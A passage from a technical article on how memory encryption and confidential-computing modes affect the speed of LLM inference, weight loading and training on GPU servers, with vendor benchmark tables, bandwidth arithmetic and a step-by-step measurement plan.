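| *Confidential LLM Inference* (Intel support) | One H100, AMD host | Llama 2 7B inference | 4.4–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang (vendor) | B300, Intel host | Inference at a limited request rate | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang (vendor) | B300, Intel host | Dense models at full load | 13–14% |
| Yin and Wang (vendor) | B300, Intel host | Mixture-of-experts models at full load | 25–28% |
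| Asad and Grunseid (vendor) | One B200, Intel host | Qwen3-8B inference, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid (vendor) | One B200, Intel host | Qwen2.5-72B inference, modified software | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid (vendor) | Eight B200s, Intel host | Mixture-of-experts inference, tuned | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid (vendor) | Eight B200s, Intel host | Training with 16-bit numbers | Steps take 11–13% longer |
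| Asad and Grunseid (vendor) | Eight B200s, Intel host | Training with 8-bit numbers | Steps take 24% longer |

Software accounts for much of the spread. Asad and Grunseid found that sending the GPU one piece of work took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. One version of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, did this about 185 times for each step of text generation. At 12 extra microseconds each, that added about 2.2 ms to a step that normally took 4.5 ms, and throughput fell by a third. Recording the whole sequence as a "CUDA graph" reduces this overhead because the processor can launch it with a single command. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

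The 34–39% loss has a related cause. The serving software normally copies each new token to the host while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for the copy, so the GPU sits idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which removed nearly all of the loss.

Yin and Wang found the same problem in vLLM. The option `--no-async-scheduling`, which stops vLLM from trying to overlap copying with other work, raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. The best result without confidential mode was 4,522. *EnclaveX* (2026), which tested an H200, also points to the extra copies between protected and unprotected memory.

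Encrypting NVLink reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 11–18% in direct transfers, and software can't remove this loss. Training is affected more because the GPUs exchange more data.

Both companies have a commercial interest in reporting small losses, but they also published unfavorable results. Most of Yin and Wang's results come from single runs, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones. These losses don't apply to a server that uses only plain TME or SME.

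### A worked example of loading weights

Loading a model is the point at which an ordinary GPU server relies most on host memory. Suppose the server has two processors, each with eight channels of DDR5-5600, and eight GPUs on PCIe 5.0 links with 16 lanes each. Each memory channel carries 8 bytes 5,600 million times a second:

```
Memory: 16 channels × 5.6 billion × 8 bytes = 717 GB/s
PCIe:   8 GPUs × 63 GB/s                    = 504 GB/s
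```

If encryption takes away 5% of the memory bandwidth, which is more than Cloudflare measured with STREAM, 681 GB/s remains. That is still more than the links can carry, so encryption doesn't slow the loading of weights if they are already in DRAM and the GPUs read each byte once.

If the weights come from a disk or the network, the server writes each byte to memory and then reads it back. Keeping the links full would take 2 × 504 = 1,008 GB/s, so memory bandwidth limits loading speed even without encryption. Some loading software also copies the data from the file cache to another buffer first, which makes three passes through memory.

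| Passes through memory | Needed to fill the PCIe links | Time for 140 GB, no encryption | Time for 140 GB, 5% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (read) | 504 GB/s | 0.28 s | 0.28 s |
| 2 (write, read) | 1,008 GB/s | 0.39 s | 0.41 s |
| 3 (read, write, read) | 1,512 GB/s | 0.59 s | 0.62 s |

Even in the worst row, encryption adds about 0.03 seconds.

Real hardware doesn't reach these theoretical rates. If memory delivered only three-quarters of its 717 GB/s, a 5% loss would leave about 511 GB/s, still just enough for the first row. The links fall short too; Yin and Wang measured 55 GB/s to one B300 outside confidential mode. Data placement could matter more than either shortfall. If all the weights are in one processor's memory, only eight channels can supply them, and half the GPUs have to fetch their share across the link between the processors.

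The source of the weights is usually slower than any of this. A 400-gigabit network card delivers at most 50 GB/s, so 140 GB of weights takes at least 2.8 seconds to arrive.

The software that loads a model can be slower still. In confidential mode, Yin and Wang loaded a 59 GiB model onto a B300 in 287 seconds with vLLM's default loader and in 8.4 seconds with one they had designed for that mode. Since both runs used confidential mode, the difference reflects the choice of loader rather than the slowdown from encryption. When loads are slow, the loader is worth checking before the firmware settings.

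### Workloads that depend on host memory

**Inference on the processor** is the most sensitive to slower memory, because producing one token for one user requires reading nearly all the weights of a dense model. At 717 GB/s, a 140 GB model can't exceed 5.1 tokens per second, and at 681 GB/s the limit is 4.9. Serving many users together lets the processor use each read for several tokens, so it spends more of its time calculating. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, the loss under TDX fell from 7–10% to 4–7% as the number of simultaneous requests grew.

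**Offloaded optimizer state** also uses a lot of bandwidth if the host processor runs the Adam algorithm. For each weight, the processor reads 12 bytes of state and a two-byte gradient, then writes 12 bytes of state and a two-byte weight. With 70 billion weights, it moves 1,960 GB per training step, which takes 2.73 seconds at 717 GB/s without encryption and 2.88 seconds at 681 GB/s with it. If the GPUs must wait, encryption adds about 0.15 seconds to each step, which would be noticeable in a five-second step but not in a one-minute step.

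**Offloaded attention caches** are less of a problem under plain TME or SME. Sending 1.1 GiB back to a GPU takes about 21 ms at 55 GB/s, and the DIMMs can supply data much faster than one link can carry it. The encryption could matter if all the GPUs saved and restored caches at once. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, which restored that much data for each request, confidential mode raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 ms. Turning off vLLM's overlapped scheduling brought it back to 413 ms.

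**Data preparation** includes decompressing, shuffling and tokenizing text before training. How much encryption slows this work depends on the program. In Larabel's tests, SME slowed heavy compression with Zstandard by 5.7% but made no real difference to decompression, which training servers do more often than compression. Searching a large index of documents probably behaves more like the Graph500 test. A slowdown in any of this work affects training only if the GPUs run out of prepared data.

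### A test plan

An operator can measure the slowdown on one server before changing the rest. The test should compare runs with TME or TSME on and off, and keep everything else the same, including the firmware version, kernel, drivers and memory modules. On Intel, TME bypass must be off in the encrypted runs, or the test will measure unencrypted memory twice.

1. **Fix the conditions.** Sebastian, Gao and Chen (2024), in *Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (Intel® TDX) Performance Analysis Reference Documentation*, recommend turning off the processor's sleep states, fixing its clock speed, and keeping each program on the same processor as its memory. *CVM Explained* (2025), which compares TDX and SEV-SNP, also reports turning off hyperthreading. These settings suit the memory tests. For loading and inference, the server's normal settings give a more useful answer.
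2. **Restart and confirm the setting** by reading register 982H or `tsme_status`.
3. **Measure latency and bandwidth.** Intel's Memory Latency Checker does both:

```
./mlc --idle_latency -b4g -e -r -l128 -c0 -j0
./mlc
```

The first command reads a 4 GB buffer in random order, so the caches can't hide the delay. The second reports peak bandwidth and the latency under load. On AMD, STREAM can measure bandwidth instead.

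4. **Time a model load** twice, once from disk and once from the file cache. This command empties the cache before the first load:

```
sync; echo 3 | sudo tee /proc/sys/vm/drop_caches
```

   The version printed in Intel's guide lacks a space before the `>` sign, so it leaves the cache full.

5. **Measure tokens per second** and the wait for the first token, with the model, prompt lengths and number of users that the server will have in production. For training with offloaded state, measure the time per step instead.
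6. **Repeat everything,** alternating between on and off so that a gradual change, such as a warming room, doesn't favor one setting. Sebastian and colleagues ask for at least three runs of each.

On a server with plain TME or SME, the earlier measurements suggest roughly these results:

| Measurement | Likely effect of encryption |
|---|---|
| Latency of an idle system | About 10–20 ns more |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 0–5% less |
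| Load time from disk or network | Too small to see |
| Tokens per second, model on GPUs | Too small to see |
| Tokens per second, model on the processor | 0–5% fewer |
| Training step with offloaded optimizer state | Longer by up to the loss of bandwidth |

A few runs can't detect a very small loss of speed. If results typically vary by 2% from run to run (one standard deviation), the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 1.3%, so a measured loss below 2.5% could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a 1% loss would take more than 30 runs of each setting, but few operators need that precision.

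If tokens per second on the GPUs fall by 10% while memory latency and bandwidth barely change, encryption is probably not the cause. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16% loss on a workload whose true loss was 2%, because earlier programs had left a GPU in a bad state. They now restart the machine between runs.
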